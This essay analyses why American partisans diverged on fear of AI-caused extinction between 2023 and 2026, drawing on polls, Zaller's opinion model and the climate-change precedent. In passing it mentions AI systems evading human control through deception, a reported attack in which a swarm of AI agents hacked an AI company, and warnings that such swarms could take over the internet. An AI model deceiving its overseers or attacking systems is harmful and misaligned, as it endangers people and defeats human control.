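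Two people with exactly the same fear of AI can therefore want different policies. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if American companies continue at their present speed, and a 6% chance if they slow down. Both also think that slowing down would raise the chance of a lasting Chinese lead from 30% to 50%. A slowdown would then remove 4 points of one risk and add 20 points of the other. It is worthwhile if

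4 × C > 20 × L

where C is how bad the catastrophe would be and L is how bad a Chinese lead would be. A person who thinks the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad should support the slowdown. A person who thinks a Chinese lead would mean losing a war, and considers that a third as bad as the catastrophe, should oppose it. Both could truthfully tell a pollster that they were "very concerned" about AI.

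Hardly anyone would say that a Chinese lead was a fifth as bad as human extinction. But a person can still oppose a slowdown because they doubt it would work. If Chinese companies would soon build the same dangerous systems, an American slowdown might reduce the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. The slowdown would then be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than 40 times as bad as a Chinese lead.

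An agreement between countries could avoid much of this drawback, because neither side would fall behind, but the parties' voters disagree about that too. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently (Balara). The question didn't mention China, and Republicans who would welcome a Chinese slowdown may doubt that China would keep its word.

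Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents to Politico's September poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and potentially fall behind, and that Trump voters in particular prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China. This fits the idea that competition with China divides people who share a fear of AI, but it doesn't prove it, because Trump voters who already opposed a slowdown could have used China to justify their view.

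Concern about falling behind China also doesn't seem to turn most Republicans against regulation. In April, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when told that the US might lose its lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters, including a majority of Republicans, chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara).

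"Careful" development may seem to require giving up very little, whereas a pause plainly means that American companies stop while others continue. Older Americans' answers show how a person can want both protection and an American lead in AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI highly important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. In the May Fox News poll, older voters were also more likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation, with 88% doing so compared with 66% of younger voters.

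## Why was there no partisan gap at first?

Democrats and Republicans were probably about equally worried in 2023 because AI catastrophe hadn't yet become a party issue. Many people also weren't firm in their answers, and some of the two sides' reasons for worry may have cancelled out. Climate change also worried Republicans and Democrats about equally in 1990, but by 2010 it divided them more than any other national problem Gallup asked about.

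### Zaller's model

The best-known account of how party leaders shape opinion comes from the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, argued that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues and instead put an answer together when someone asks. His model has three stages:

- **Receive.** People who follow politics closely hear more of what politicians and the media say.
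- **Accept.** People reject messages that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough about politics to notice the clash.
- **Sample.** When a pollster asks a question, people answer from whatever thoughts come to mind most easily.

Suppose everyone starts with one alarming and one reassuring thought about AI, and answers a pollster by picking one of their thoughts at random. A person's chance of saying "concerned" is the share of their thoughts that are alarming, which starts at 50%.

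Suppose leaders make ten statements in favour of each position they take, whether one party holds it or both do. Attentive people hear eight of the ten and inattentive people hear two. Attentive people reject everything they hear from the other party's leaders. Inattentive people reject only half, because they often don't notice which party a speaker belongs to. If both parties' leaders take the same position, nobody has a reason to reject any of the statements.

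| What leaders do | Attentive Democrats | Attentive Republicans | Inattentive Democrats | Inattentive Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both parties warn | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Democrats warn, Republicans reassure | 90% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Only Democrats warn | 90% | 50% | 75% | 67% |

In the third row, an attentive Democrat has accepted eight warnings, so nine of her ten thoughts are alarming. An inattentive Democrat has accepted two warnings and one reassurance, so three of her five thoughts are alarming.

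No gap opens between the parties if their leaders agree or say nothing. If the leaders disagree, the gap is 80 points among attentive people and 20 points among the rest. If only Democratic leaders speak, Republicans' views change much less than Democrats' views. That resembles the change in YouGov's figures between 2023 and 2026, when liberals' concern rose and conservatives' concern did not change, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

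Commentators across the political spectrum praised President Nixon's wage and price controls in 1971. A survey of political activists happened to be under way when he announced them. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of the same book, reports that support among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Support among the public as a whole rose by about 10 points over the following weeks.

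The Vietnam War is Zaller's main example of a split. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) recalls that between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. This makes sense if the prominent message in favour of the war reached both groups and the less prominent message against it reached only the best informed. If liberals had been thinking the war through for themselves, there would be no obvious reason for the moderately informed to become more supportive first.

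Supporters of the two parties can even switch positions on an issue. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important in 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under Barack Obama. Both differences were largest among the best informed.

Zaller's model explains the lack of a partisan gap in 2023 only if political leaders hadn't yet taken opposing sides on AI catastrophe. It also helps show whether leaders were silent or in agreement, because it predicts that attentive people will be more worried than others only if they have been hearing warnings. In YouGov's December 2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were 13 points more concerned than adults overall. That seems to fit agreement (the second row of the table) better than silence (the first). But the warnings needn't have come from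 politicians. The best-known ones in 2023 came from researchers and company heads, who had no party label that would lead either side to reject them.

### Weakly held answers

The parties may have given similar answers because few people in either had thought about the question. In April 2023, more Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause, which suggests that some hadn't thought it through. Concern among under-30s then more than halved in two years, which would be unlikely if their beliefs had been settled.

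But guessing can only shrink a gap. If 40% of respondents answered at random, they would say "concerned" equally often in both parties, and a 10-point gap among everyone else would appear as 6 points. A gap that size would have been easy to detect in YouGov's poll of more than 20,000 people. A 10-point gap would have disappeared completely only if nearly everyone had guessed. In that case, young and old people would also have given the same answers, but they were 30 points apart in the second April poll.

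Loosely held answers therefore don't explain the parity very well by themselves, but they do help explain how it could end so quickly. Zaller's model assumes that most political opinions are held this loosely, and a new message changes the mix of thoughts more when a person has few thoughts about the subject. In the example above, one new warning raises the chance of an alarmed answer from 50% to 67% for someone with two thoughts, but only to 52% for someone with ten alarming and ten reassuring thoughts.

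Researchers can measure how firmly people hold an opinion by timing their answers. Jon Krosnick and two fellow psychologists did this for global warming before and after a national debate in late 1997. According to *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, the average answer time fell from 3.3 seconds to 2.9, and the share of people who were extremely or very sure of their opinions rose from 28% to 34%. Timing answers about AI, or interviewing the same people twice, would show whether opinions about AI have become firmer since 2023. If people hold their opinions loosely, many will change their answers between interviews even when the national percentage stays the same.

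### Reasons that cancel out

Democrats and Republicans can also be equally worried for different reasons. Suppose 25% of Republicans worry about AI because they see it as a moral threat and another 20% because they believe the experts' warnings. If 20% of Democrats worry for the first reason and another 25% for the second, 45% of each party is worried. A gap would open if one of the reasons became more common in only one party.

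The two parties seem to approach AI with different concerns. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) studied German and American views on what AI systems should be allowed to say. Drawing on earlier research, it predicted that Republicans would accept limits for the sake of safety, which fits conservative ideas about security and protection, and that Democrats would see them as a way to promote fairness and inclusion. These predictions concern chatbots' output, so they make it plausible, but do not show, that offsetting motives also shaped partisans' views on extinction.

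Age probably lowered Republicans' concern slightly in 2023, since they were older on average and older people were less concerned in YouGov's polls. There may also have been a larger offsetting factor, because Republicans disliked AI more in general but weren't more afraid of extinction. Either something else raised Democrats' fear about as much as dislike of AI raised Republicans' fear, or disliking AI has little to do with expecting it to kill everyone.

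If there was no gap mainly because the two parties' different reasons cancelled out, wording that favoured one side's reasons should have produced one. The Reuters/Ipsos statement about "humankind's future" may have done that, since it produced the only clear Republican lead. But the other four polls also differed widely in wording, and the parties were within 3 points of each other in all of them. It would take some luck for two unrelated sets of reasons to balance that closely each time. Offsetting reasons probably mattered a little, most likely on the vaguer questions.

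### A technology without a party meaning

People may not yet associate a new technology with either party. In the review *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017), the political scientist Deborah Guber distinguishes "hard" issues, which seem to need technical knowledge, from "easy" ones, which people answer from habit and loyalty. She argues that climate change was once a hard issue for everyone and has become an easy one for many. Extinction from AI was surely a hard issue in 2023.

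If so, the parties should have agreed about the danger and disagreed only when a question involved an issue that already divided them. This happened in 2023, when they agreed about the risk of extinction but not about a new federal agency to regulate AI.

Environmental polls used to show the same pattern. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, cites a 1998 study by Stephen Klineberg and two colleagues, who found that liberals and conservatives reported very similar levels of worry about environmental problems. They differed more on policy, which the researchers attributed to questions that mentioned taxes or the role of government.

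This explanation is compatible with Zaller's model, because opposing statements by leaders are an obvious way for a subject to become associated with a party. But people might also come to associate AI with a party because of who owns the companies, who uses the products, or who loses work to them. A gap could then open even if no politician ever mentioned extinction.

### How Americans split over climate change

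In Gallup's 1990 poll, Democrats, Republicans and independents worried almost equally about each of six environmental problems, including global warming. Guber combined the six answers into a score from 0 to 18 and compared liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans who were otherwise similar. Liberal Democrats scored about 1 point higher in 1990, 2 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

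Gallup has also asked when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the percentages who said the effects had already begun, as reported in *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016).

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | +12 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 |
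| 2016 | 75% | 41% | +34 |

Each poll had just over 1,000 respondents, so each gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. From 1997 to 2016 the gap grew by 30 points. As with AI, most of the change was among Democrats, who became more convinced and accounted for 23 of those points. Republicans' answers changed little before 2008, dropped sharply by 2010 and then partly recovered.

Politicians split over the environment long before voters did. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 with no votes against, but by 1976 researchers had found that House Democrats voted for environmental measures more often than House Republicans, even after allowing for differences between their districts. Two leading researchers concluded in 1980 that party still wasn't crucial to the public's concern about the environment, and in 1990 Gallup found almost no partisan division among its respondents.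 Guber writes that between 1990 and 1997 conservatives fought the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, partly by disputing the science.

A disagreement in Congress evidently doesn't divide the public unless people hear about it, and few seem to have been following the one over global warming. When Pew Research Center asked in 1997 what the "greenhouse effect" was, 38% failed to pick "environmental danger" from a list whose other options were a new advance in agriculture and a new architectural style.

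In autumn 1997, Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and a new sample of 725 just after. They counted 12 television stories about global warming in the three months before and 224 in the next three.

The share of Americans who thought the world had probably been warming hardly changed, from 77% before the debate to 79% afterwards. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, so the gap grew from 4 to 17 points. If each poll included about 100 people in each of these groups, the 13-point change has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap also widened by 7 to 13 points on three other questions, which makes a real change more likely, although the same people answered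 all four.

### Did the attentive split first?

The 1997 surveys only partly fit Zaller's prediction that the most attentive people diverge first. Before the debate, strong Democrats and strong Republicans who said they knew a lot or a moderate amount about global warming were 9 points apart on whether it had been happening. Among those who said they knew little or nothing, the gap was 1 point. So the better informed may well have split first, but the debate mainly moved the less informed. Their gap grew to 20 points, while the gap among the better informed grew only to 11.

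By 2010 the pattern again looked more like the one Zaller described. Guber found that Democrats who said they understood global warming well were far more worried about it than other Democrats, while Republicans who said they understood it well were less worried than other Republicans.

Two opposite effects could explain these results. People have to pay some attention to hear what leaders say, but those who know little about a subject need more guidance. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, cites earlier research that leaders' signals work best when an issue is complex or people are little involved in it. A few months of heavy television coverage would carry those signals to people who don't normally hear them. *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns 2007) argues for a rival theory, that opinion depends on the balance of the messages people receive, regardless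 of how many they receive. In that case, the opinions of attentive and inattentive people could shift together.

AI is a complex subject that few people follow closely, so inattentive partisans might well be quick to take their party's side. If the partisan gap on AI were no wider among attentive people, that would count against Zaller's account, but voters could still have been following their leaders.

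### Who led whom on climate?

Most of the climate studies suggest that party leaders shifted before voters. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and tracked scepticism about climate change from 1986 to 2014. It linked the growth of scepticism among Republicans to signals from party leaders, above all Democrats. According to Big Think's report on the study, the signals came before the changes in opinion, and changes in opinion didn't predict later signals. The study also included an experiment with about 3,000 online volunteers, in which a message from a politician made some of them more sceptical.

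They interpret this as a backlash in which Republicans heard Al Gore and other Democrats warn about the climate and became less concerned about it. In the worked example above, by contrast, a Republican who rejects a Democrat's warning keeps the view he already had. There is little sign of a lasting backlash over AI, because conservatives were about as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023.

Dunlap and colleagues put more weight on an organised campaign of denial by fossil-fuel companies, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media. Merkley and Stecula replied, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, that there is relatively little evidence that this campaign directly reached or influenced the public. But it could have influenced the public indirectly. Dunlap and colleagues argue that it made scepticism normal among Republican politicians and activists, and ordinary Republicans could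 then have picked up that scepticism from them. Both accounts could be right about different stages.

Republicans were probably listening to their own leaders as well as reacting against Democrats. The climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz told Axios in 2018 that Republicans' belief in climate change peaked in 2008, when John McCain, whom he called a "climate champion", was running for president, and then dropped 14% by 2010. The sociologists Brulle and Jenkins found that public concern rose in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, and fell sharply once Republicans and conservatives mobilised against it in the Senate. The country was also in a deep recession, so politics may not explain the whole fall.

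Timing can also mislead because politicians try to guess what voters will want. If politicians take a position because they expect their supporters to welcome it, their statements will come first even though the voters are partly the cause. Zaller came to think that his 1992 book had neglected this and overstated the influence of leaders' signals.

Some voters also change party to match their views. According to research that Zaller reviews, some well-informed people who cared deeply about abortion switched parties in the 1990s, while those who cared less tended to adopt their party's position. Few people ranked AI among their top issues in 2026, so not many are likely to have changed party over it.

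Political leaders don't shape every belief about science. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate as a party issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Magnus, an econometrician, concluded that social pressure had shaped American climate opinion much more than the media had. If that's right, people may learn their side's view from friends and neighbours as much as from politicians.

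### Where AI differs from climate change

Before most Americans had heard of global warming, Democratic politicians already had a stronger record on the environment, and the fossil-fuel industry had an obvious reason to oppose action on it. Democrats had no comparable history with AI. If anything, Republicans started out more suspicious of it.

Fossil-fuel companies helped spread doubt about global warming, whereas several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A Republican who trusted business more than scientists had a reason to doubt global warming that didn't apply to AI.

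There is also less evidence about extinction from AI than about climate change. Scientists can measure whether the planet has warmed, and nearly all of them agree on the main cause. Warnings of extinction from AI are forecasts of something that has never happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. People might rely on their leaders even more than they did over climate, or they might find it easier to change their minds again.

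The AI gap also opened faster. YouGov's ideological gap moved 20 points in about three years, while Gallup's partisan gap on warming moved 30 points in eleven. The comparison is rough, since YouGov asked about worry and Gallup asked whether warming had already begun. American politics was more polarised by 2023 than in 1997, so a new issue could be expected to divide the parties sooner.

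## Did the gap follow party leaders' positions?

The gap on extinction appeared after Republican leaders had turned against AI safety rules, but before Donald Trump called extinction from AI a hoax. This order fits the idea that voters followed their leaders. But liberals accounted for most of the change in opinion, which fits the idea less well because most of the statements about AI came from Republican leaders.

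### Rules before danger

The parties first took different formal positions on rules for AI. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and share the results of safety tests. Its list of worrying abilities included evading human control through deception, but most of the order dealt with matters other than catastrophe, including fraud, discrimination and jobs.

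Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democrats' next presidential candidate, gave a speech on AI in London that directed attention away from extinction and towards everyday harms. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, but argued that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

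Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The platform took no position on whether AI was dangerous, but Trump told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing out there. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes Trump as an AI accelerationist from the start, which fits his policies better than his remarks at that time.

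In 2024, Republican leaders criticized Biden's AI rules but did not claim that AI was safe. That fits polls from the period, in which Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about extinction from AI.

### Trump's first year back

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Vance went further than the platform by dismissing the worry as well as the rules.

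Even so, the administration hadn't ruled out the danger. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the United States might need to pause AI development. Vance said he didn't know, and that a pause might give China the lead. The administration's AI plan in July called for building quickly, but also for research into controlling AI systems.

Republicans in Congress then split over state laws. On 22 May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to remove that provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had. Most of the Republican objections concerned children's safety, musicians'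 rights and the powers of the states, so few voters on either side are likely to have learned much about extinction from the debate.

In December 2025, Trump went ahead without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were still pressing ahead with their laws.

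### Dissenters in both parties

Several well-known Republicans warned about AI throughout this period. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced models. In September 2025 the two introduced a bill that would have made developers submit their models to federal testing, including for loss of control. The next month, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws.

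Some leading Democrats promoted AI or resisted safety rules. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models, though he signed a milder law a year later. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, had supported it. In his last week as president, Biden issued an order that opened federal land to AI data centres.

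Such mixed signals should weaken any effect leaders have on voters, because a Republican could hear warnings from Hawley or Bannon and reassurance from Vance. They may also explain why the gap stayed small for so long after the parties split over Biden's order. But far more people hear what a president says than what a senator says, so after January 2025 the average Republican probably heard more reassurance than warning.

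### September 2026

The warnings that made AI catastrophe a leading news story came from inside the industry. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

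On Thursday 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he was not, and that his concern was losing to China. He thought the United States was about a year ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling for companies and governments to slow down. He was worried about a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk said they agreed with his concerns.

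Republican leaders replied the next day, but they didn't all make the same argument:

- **Trump** blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that guardrails were possible, though PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) noted that he gave no specifics.
- **Mike Johnson**, the House Speaker, opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer, which implies that it could be unsafe.
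- **David Sacks**, Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening. He suspected that they were partly trying to avoid being sued.

On Monday 14 September, Trump abandoned the talk of guardrails. He posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He accused Democrats of stoking the panic and, Basu writes, put it in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. But in the same series of posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

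Those posts gave Republicans the clearest party signal yet about the danger itself. Until then, a voter could have seen the warnings as an argument among technologists. Democrats also responded, but less prominently. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive.

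### Which came first?

The table sets these events beside the polls that bear most directly on extinction.

| Date | Leaders | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs his order on AI | |
| Probably November 2023 | | Liberals and conservatives: −3 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | | Democrats and Republicans: −3 (±10) |
| July 2024 | Republican platform promises to repeal the order | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | |
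| 11 February 2025 | Vance dismisses worry about safety in Paris | |
| 5–7 March 2025 | | Democrats and Republicans: +3 (±10) |
| May–July 2025 | House votes to block state AI laws; Senate refuses | |
| December 2025 | Trump acts against state AI laws | |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | | Democrats and Republicans, on "a technology": +9 (±7) |
| 10–14 September 2026 | Trump denies the danger and calls it a hoax | |
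| Published by 15 September 2026 | | Liberals and conservatives: +17 (about ±9) |

The first clear gap came about a year after Vance's speech and more than six months before Trump's denial. The March 2025 poll showed no clear sign that the speech and the revocation had quickly divided voters, but its margin of error is so wide that it could have missed a gap of 10 points.

Another survey makes a large early effect less likely. Clearer Thinking, a group that designs tools for better reasoning, asked Americans about 16 worries about AI. The technical report by Travis M. dates the data to October 2025, eight months after Paris. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Together, the personal characteristics in its statistical model explained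 only 8% of the differences between people. An average across 16 worries could hide a gap on extinction, but a broad drop in Republicans' concern about AI should have shown up.

The lag does little to weaken the theory that voters followed their leaders, because leaders' statements about AI danger before September 2026 were scattered and got little attention. Few Americans probably heard a speech given in Paris. In 1997, by contrast, the gap on global warming grew within about three months because television covered the subject almost daily.

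A worse problem is that much else was happening when the gap opened, some time between March 2025 and February 2026. Trump was president, AI was improving quickly and companies were building data centres across the country. Any of these could have helped to cause the gap.

Opinions of AI companies also split by party in those years. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation only 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026. The gap moved in the same direction for several other technology companies. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was just 1 point. The administration had fought with Anthropic in public and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if Republicans were taking their view of each company from Trump. But the poll didn't include Anthropic before 2026, so we can't tell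 whether its gap had changed, and its reputation for caution might have appealed to Democrats anyway.

### Did the September warnings cause the +17?

YouGov's figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives were online by 15 September, one day after Trump's posts about a hoax. YouGov's earlier polls with this question took three to seven days, and writing up the results takes more time. Unless this poll was unusually fast, YouGov had finished most or all of its interviews before those posts, and probably most of them before Amodei's essay.

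It is harder to tell whether the poll came before or after the news of Coxon's resignation, because the news was out by 9 September and YouGov could have been interviewing people that week. The news may even have prompted the poll, as the open letter on a pause seems to have prompted the one in April 2023. So the liberals' 61% may partly reflect initial alarm at the resignation.

People who followed the news had reasons to worry more even before the September burst. One was the attack on Hugging Face. Another was a July letter in which 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the government to create ways of pacing AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

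Polls give no sign that Trump's hoax posts widened the gap by making Republicans less alarmed. In a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, after the posts, 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 28% said they were very concerned about AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

Many of Trump's own voters didn't accept the claim. In a Public First poll for Politico, conducted on 13–15 September while Trump was posting, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If Republicans and those who lean towards them make up a little over two fifths of adults, at least a fifth of that group must have disapproved, even if everyone else did too. If one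 in ten of everyone else approved, the share of Republicans and leaners who disapproved rises to about a third.

Republicans' views on the speed of AI development may have changed more. The share who thought AI was developing too quickly seems to have fallen by about 16 points between June and the end of September, though the two figures come from different pollsters. Trump, Johnson and Sacks had spent much of September arguing about a slowdown, and two of the three hadn't denied that AI was dangerous, so it would make sense for their supporters to change their minds about the slowdown first.

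### Why did liberals move and conservatives not?

YouGov found that concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives. If Republican leaders' reassurance alone explained the gap, conservatives' concern should have fallen while liberals' stayed the same. Three explanations could fit YouGov's result, and two of them involve leaders.

First, frightening news about AI would have raised concern among both liberals and conservatives, but reassurance from Republican leaders may have cancelled the rise among conservatives. Second, conservatives may never have reacted to the news, in which case there was no rise for leaders to cancel. Third, liberals who distrust Trump may have taken his enthusiasm for AI as a reason to fear it. Merkley and Stecula saw this kind of backlash among Republicans over climate change.

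In the simplified version of Zaller's model, people answer from the alarming and reassuring thoughts in their heads. This version shows how the first explanation could leave conservatives' answers unchanged. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier example, except that ten warnings now come from experts with no party label, so nobody rejects them.

| Who speaks | Attentive Democrats | Attentive Republicans | Inattentive Democrats | Inattentive Republicans |
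|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only experts, who warn | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Experts warn, Republican leaders reassure | 90% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

In the second row, an attentive Republican has accepted eight of the ten warnings and eight of the ten reassurances. She started with one thought of each kind, so she now has nine of each and is no more likely to say "concerned" than before. An attentive Democrat has heard the same reassurances and rejected them all. The Republican's thoughts balance exactly because the example uses equal numbers of warnings and reassurances, but in reality an exact balance would be unlikely.

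The polls contain some evidence that something kept concern down among conservatives, since the national figures suggest that it rose well beyond liberals. Republicans' concern also dipped between March 2024 and March 2025, the period of the platform, the revocation and Vance's speech. But the dip may have been chance, and something other than party leaders could have kept conservatives calm.

The evidence for a backlash against Trump is only indirect. In a Pew poll from 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 54% of Republicans. Democrats may therefore fear AI more because they distrust the people in charge of it, rather than because of anything those people said about extinction.

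Better survey questions could distinguish between the first two explanations. The attentive Republican in the table has 18 thoughts about AI, while one who had ignored the news would still have two, and both would be equally likely to tell a pollster they were concerned. If asked to list reasons for and against worrying, the attentive Republican would give many of each and the other very few. So if leaders held conservatives back, well-informed conservatives should be more torn than they were in 2023.

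Pollsters could also look at Republicans who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. If reassurance from Trump kept concern down, concern should have risen among these Republicans about as much as among moderates. A single poll can't settle this, because worrying about AI may have made them disapprove. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show which came first. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) already has answers by party from two rounds of interviews before September 2026, so its respondents are good candidates for a third round.

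### Experiments with party cues

An experiment can isolate the effect of leaders by randomly choosing which people learn a leader's position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) reports such an experiment with 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. Some respondents read arguments and evidence for a position, some learned that their party's leader (Trump or Biden) opposed it, and some got both. The leader's view often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on those who weren't told.

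If AI is similar, warnings still raise Republicans' concern while Trump's reassurance lowers it, and the net change is the sum of the two effects. The second row of the table works this way, so the result makes the first explanation more believable. However, the experiment measured support for policies, not belief in a catastrophe.

Messages about extinction can also change opinion without party cues. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, and no less concerned about present harms. Because the headlines carried no party cues, the experiments did not measure how much of that effect a president could cancel.

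An experiment on the partisan gap would need to combine the two designs. Researchers could randomly show Republicans Trump's claim that extinction from AI is a hoax, a warning from a Republican such as Hawley, or nothing, and then ask YouGov's question about the end of the human race. If about 45% of Republicans are concerned, researchers would need roughly 390 in each condition to detect a 10-point effect four times out of five, and about 1,550 to detect a 5-point effect. The experiment should also show Trump's claim to Democrats, because a backlash against it would raise their concern.

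Such an experiment would have been more informative before September 2026. Many Republicans, including those who would be in the control group, have now heard Trump's opinion, so showing it to them again may change little even if it mattered a lot the first time. The Republican warning is now the better test because fewer people will have heard it.

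## What else could explain the gap?

Democrats could have become more afraid of AI than Republicans even if no politician had mentioned extinction. The best-supported explanation is that they lost confidence in the government's ability to control AI after Donald Trump returned to office. Dislike of AI companies and worry about the environment may have added to the gap. Changes in who belongs to each party probably added little.

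### Distrust of the party in power

A person who thinks AI is dangerous may not worry much if she trusts the government to control it. If her trust depends on which party is in power, her fear should too. Republicans should then have been more worried under Joe Biden, and Democrats more worried under Donald Trump. Republican and Democratic voters swapped places in this way over the budget deficit when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush.

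The parties did swap places on trust itself. The table shows the percentages in each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
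| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The 2026 figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and counts people who lean toward a party with that party. Each 2026 gap has a margin of error of about 3 points.

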